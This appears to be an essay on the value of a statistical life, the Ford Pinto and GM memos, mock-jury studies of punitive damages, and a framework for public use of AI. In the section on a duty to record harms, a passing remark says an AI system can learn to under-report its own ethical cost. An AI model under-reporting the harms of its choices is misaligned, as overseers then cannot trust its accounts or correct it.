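If 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death and would each pay $900 to remove it, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. It applies to small risks, since few people would accept certain death in exchange for that sum. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) explains that most American estimates come from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. At the time, the US Department of Transportation used a value of $9.2 million.

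An episode from 1982 suggests that openly putting a price on lives can help protect them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed a rule on informing workers about hazards. Because it regarded lives as too sacred to value, it counted only lost earnings and medical expenses, which in effect gave each life a very low price. The estimated benefits were therefore lower than the costs, and the White House budget office rejected the rule. The agency appealed, and officials asked Viscusi to settle the dispute. He valued each life at $3 million, about ten times the agency's figure, which raised the benefits above the costs, and the Reagan administration approved the rule.

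The value of a statistical life is an average, and people differ widely. Workers in risky jobs accept far less than $9 million per expected death, while some in safer jobs require $20 million or more. Richer people also pay more for safety. American agencies generally use one figure for everyone, so a rule that protects poor workers doesn't count for less. The Environmental Protection Agency once tried reducing the value by 37% for people over 65. Because the agency disclosed the reduction, the public was able to object to the "senior discount", and after the outcry the agency dropped the idea.

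The figure is also the same whether a decision makes people safer or puts them at risk. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes a survey in which shoppers would pay $1.04 more for an insecticide that reduced a risk of injury by 5 in 10,000. When the researchers proposed an increase of 1 in 10,000 instead, 77% refused to buy the product, and the rest wanted $2.86 off the price, nearly 14 times as much per unit of risk. Viscusi would keep the standard value unless someone can show that this reaction is rational. But disliking an imposed risk is not obviously a mistake, and residents beside a delivery route may feel the same way.

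### What the Ford Pinto memo calculated

The most notorious written tradeoff is a Ford memo from the 1970s. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) said Ford had delayed safety improvements to the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end crash, because a cost-benefit analysis had shown they weren't profitable. In the popular version of the story, Ford decided it was cheaper to let Pinto drivers burn than to spend $11 per car on the improvements.

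Ford made the memo's calculation in anticipation of a federal regulation, and Viscusi confirms that it had nothing to do with rear impacts. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces the calculation, whose heading refers to a rollover test. The calculation covered 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, far more than the two million or so Pintos on the road.

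| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Vehicles saved | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |

The benefits add up to about $49.5 million, so the change failed the test. These corrections don't make the calculation a good one. Viscusi attributes the $200,000 to typical court awards, which mainly replace lost income and don't measure what people would pay to avoid dying. With the other figures unchanged, any value above about $690,000 per death would have reversed the result. Anyone with the memo can work this out because Ford recorded its figures instead of only "change not justified".

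### Taboo tradeoffs and mock jurors

People can think less of someone for even considering a taboo tradeoff, such as one between a life and money. In 2000, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars to save a sick boy or use it for other hospital needs. People thought less of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he saved the boy. When he faced a "tragic" tradeoff, between the lives of two boys, people thought more of him if he deliberated for a long time.

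A decision trace is evidence of deliberation, so it may damage a company's reputation in one case and improve it in another. A record that weighs cyclists' safety against the profit from delivering parcels is likely to provoke outrage. If the parcels contain urgent medicines, the same careful calculation may seem conscientious.

Calculating the costs and benefits of a moral choice can also reduce trust in the person who does it. In 2016, Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett reported five studies of how people regard those who would, or wouldn't, kill one person to save several. Participants preferred to have those who refused as social partners, and trusted them more in games played for money. The participants were judging people, though, and might hold a machine to a different standard.

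Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) tested how juries might respond to a company that weighs the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. In the experiment, 489 people eligible for jury service read about a car maker that chose not to change an electrical system. The change would have prevented ten expected deaths and cost $40 million, or $4 million per life. Different groups read different accounts of how the company had decided. Each person then said whether they favoured punitive damages, which punish a company beyond compensating its victims, and how much they would award. A follow-up experiment used another 206 people.

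| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, as in court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as the regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer that the company ignored (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

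The analysis barely affected whether people wanted to punish the company, but it greatly increased the size of the penalty. The company that used the regulator's value received the largest penalty. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million acted as an anchor, a number people felt they had to exceed to make the company care more about safety.

Part of this reaction is defensible. The company with no analysis believed that any risk was insignificant, while the others had estimated the deaths and gone ahead. Most of us blame a person more for knowingly accepting a harm than for failing to notice it. But this can't explain why the award rose from $3.5 million to $10 million, because both companies had done an analysis and the one with the larger award had put a higher value on life.

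Explaining the purpose of the analysis seems to have helped. The median award fell to the level for a company that had done no analysis, though with roughly a hundred people per group, the difference between 85% and 76% could be chance. The respondents also answered a survey individually, whereas real jurors deliberate together and judges can reduce their awards. In a case about a rear-end Pinto fire, a judge reduced the jury's $125 million in punitive damages to $3.5 million. MacCoun, in *The Costs and Benefits of Letting Juries Punish Corporations*, replied to Viscusi that the result was unsurprising after the Pinto controversy. Vidmar, in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticized the wider body of mock-jury research to which Viscusi contributed for "overreaching".

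### A reason not to look

If the delivery vehicle injures a cyclist on route B, a lawyer can show the jury that its owner had recorded an ethical cost of 4 for that route and sent the vehicle anyway. A competitor whose system never estimated harm would have no such record, so the company that was open about the risk could pay more in damages for the same accident.

In 1973, a General Motors engineer valued a death at $200,000 and concluded that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. His memo was central to a 1999 case in which a jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages after six people suffered burns in a GM car. The plaintiffs argued that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. Viscusi calculates that at $7 million per life, the change would have been worth $77 per car. The memo helped expose a bad decision, but managers at GM and elsewhere could also conclude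 that the mistake was putting the calculation in writing.

GM recalled cars in 2014 because of an ignition switch it linked to 13 deaths. The 315-page report from its internal investigation mentioned no safety studies of the switch. The company had told staff to avoid words such as "defect", and managers had a name, the "GM nod", for agreeing in a meeting to something nobody intended to do. Viscusi suspects that fear of lawsuits helped create this culture, but accepts that nobody has established the link.

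A cost-benefit comparison would probably have favored GM's recall. At $9.1 million per life, preventing 13 deaths was worth $118 million, while the recall would have cost an estimated $100 million. By January 2015, the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims, which would raise the benefit to $455 million.

### Protecting the record or requiring it

Viscusi proposes a "safe harbour" for companies that follow the federal government's methods and use its value of a statistical life. If a company's analysis showed that a safety feature wasn't worth its cost, the company could use the analysis as a defence, but the injured person couldn't introduce it as evidence. If the analysis favoured the feature and the company left it out, the analysis would have no protection. Companies might eventually submit their analyses to the Department of Transportation for approval.

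This proposal would remove much of the penalty for examining a tradeoff, but the company would still supply the estimates. If it understated a harm, it could avoid paying for the safety feature and still gain legal protection. The proposal also depends on an official price for each harm. Regulators have one for the risk of death, but there is nothing comparable for a broken promise or a loss of privacy, so the proposal would cover only part of an AI system's ethical cost.

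A duty to record harms would also remove the advantage of ignorance, because every company would have a file. The EU's logging duties don't go this far, since a company can meet them without recording rejected options or weights. A duty works only if breaking it costs a company more than obeying it. Suppose a written analysis adds $9 million to what a company expects to pay after an accident, which is the difference between the largest and smallest median awards in the juror study. If regulators detect one missing record in ten, the fine has to exceed $90 million. GM's fine for failing to report its defect was $35 million, the legal maximum. Companies could also comply by writing vague entries and discussing the real tradeoff in conversation, much as an AI system can learn to under-report its own ethical cost.

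A third answer is to make companies pay for the harm itself, whether or not they wrote the tradeoff down. Viscusi suggests setting the total liability for a death at the value of a statistical life divided by the probability of detection. At $9.1 million and a 10% chance of detection, a company would owe $91 million. It would gain from finding cheap ways to prevent deaths, and keeping a record of its search would not increase what it owed. But a court would have to estimate how likely detection had been when the company acted, and jurors would have to apply the formula without adding a penalty for the memo.

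These remedies would work best together, because a safe harbour without independent checks mainly protects companies, and a duty to record without any protection encourages them to write as little as possible.

### A framework for public administrators

Public bodies have a different reason to write tradeoffs down, because they owe citizens a justification. de Fine Licht and Folland (2025), in *AI in Public Decision-Making*, propose five steps for officials who are considering an AI system:

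1. Identify the harms and benefits, using questionnaires on people's mood, satisfaction with life and sense of purpose.
2. Weigh each one by its severity, whether it was avoidable and whether it would have happened anyway. Harms count for 1.5 times as much as equal benefits.
3. Check the system for accuracy, fairness, legality and similar requirements.
4. Eliminate options that are clearly worse than others, including any that are worse under every reasonable definition of a vague term such as "fairness".
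5. If fundamental values still conflict, let the people affected take part in a public deliberation, with a right of appeal.

The factor of 1.5 is a choice rule in disguise, equivalent to harm-penalised utility with λ = 0.5.

De Fine Licht and Folland apply the steps to two Dutch cases. SyRI linked data from several agencies to detect welfare fraud until a court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that it violated the right to privacy. In the childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and some faced financial ruin. Under the framework, both systems were wrong because the harms were severe and avoidable, the systems failed on fairness and transparency, and alternatives such as targeted audits were available. Under the final step, the families would have had a hearing.

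The scores in this example are hypothetical, and de Fine Licht and Folland acknowledge that the example doesn't validate the framework. They also knew how the cases had ended, which officials would not know when choosing a system. They propose trials in public agencies to test whether the steps improve decisions.

There is also an error in the scoring. They give the Dutch harms 5 for severity, 4 for avoidability and 5 for being unique to the system, all out of 5. In their scoring key, 5 means "fully avoidable" and "unique to this intervention". But the formula subtracts the last two scores from 6 before multiplying, so the harms get a weight of

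$$5\times(6-4)\times(6-5)=10$$

out of a possible 125. An equally severe harm that would have happened anyway would get the full 125. Their own sample table uses the scales the other way round, and with that reading the formula works. An agency that followed the printed key would rank its worst harms near the bottom. But the formula is public, so a careful reader can catch the mistake before anyone uses it.

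Showing officials a correct figure may not change what they do. De Fine Licht and Folland warn of automation bias, in which a caseworker accepts a computer's output despite evidence against it. They recommend requiring staff to challenge the system at certain points and to give written reasons for following its advice. Tetlock's experiment with an administrator and Viscusi's with a car maker didn't test whether seeing a figure changes officials' decisions, because both asked people to judge somebody else's decision. A direct test would give caseworkers the same AI recommendations, some of them wrong, and show only half of the caseworkers the estimated harm. The figure would be useful if that half rejected more of the bad recommendations without rejecting more of the good ones. If they rejected more of both, the figure would only have made them more cautious.

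### When a price becomes a licence

A published price may also encourage the harm it was meant to limit. If a company knows that a regulator accepts λ = 3, it may treat each unit of harm as justified by 3 units of profit. Companies can respond similarly to a published price for a benefit. When NICE raised its range by £5,000, the maker of a medicine that adds one QALY could charge £5,000 more and keep the same place within the range.

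The worry is strongest where the people who bear the harm get nothing in return. A worker who accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk for $900 is paid and has some choice. The residents of Mill Lane receive nothing when the vehicle takes route B, even if a calculation values their safety at the workers' price. A company that wants to use that price should have to compensate the residents, or at least ask them. It could also face a limit on the risk to any one person, however large the total benefit.

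The tradeoff exists even if no one states a value for the harm. The workplace safety agency refused to put a value on life and nearly lost a rule that would have protected workers. Ford's figure of $200,000 per life was far too low, but critics could see it and explain why. Nussbaum's argument implies that a company that has found the best available option should still ask why every option was harmful. A regulator could discourage companies from treating a stated value as permission to cause harm by requiring them to report each year which harms they accepted and what they did to make those harms avoidable.
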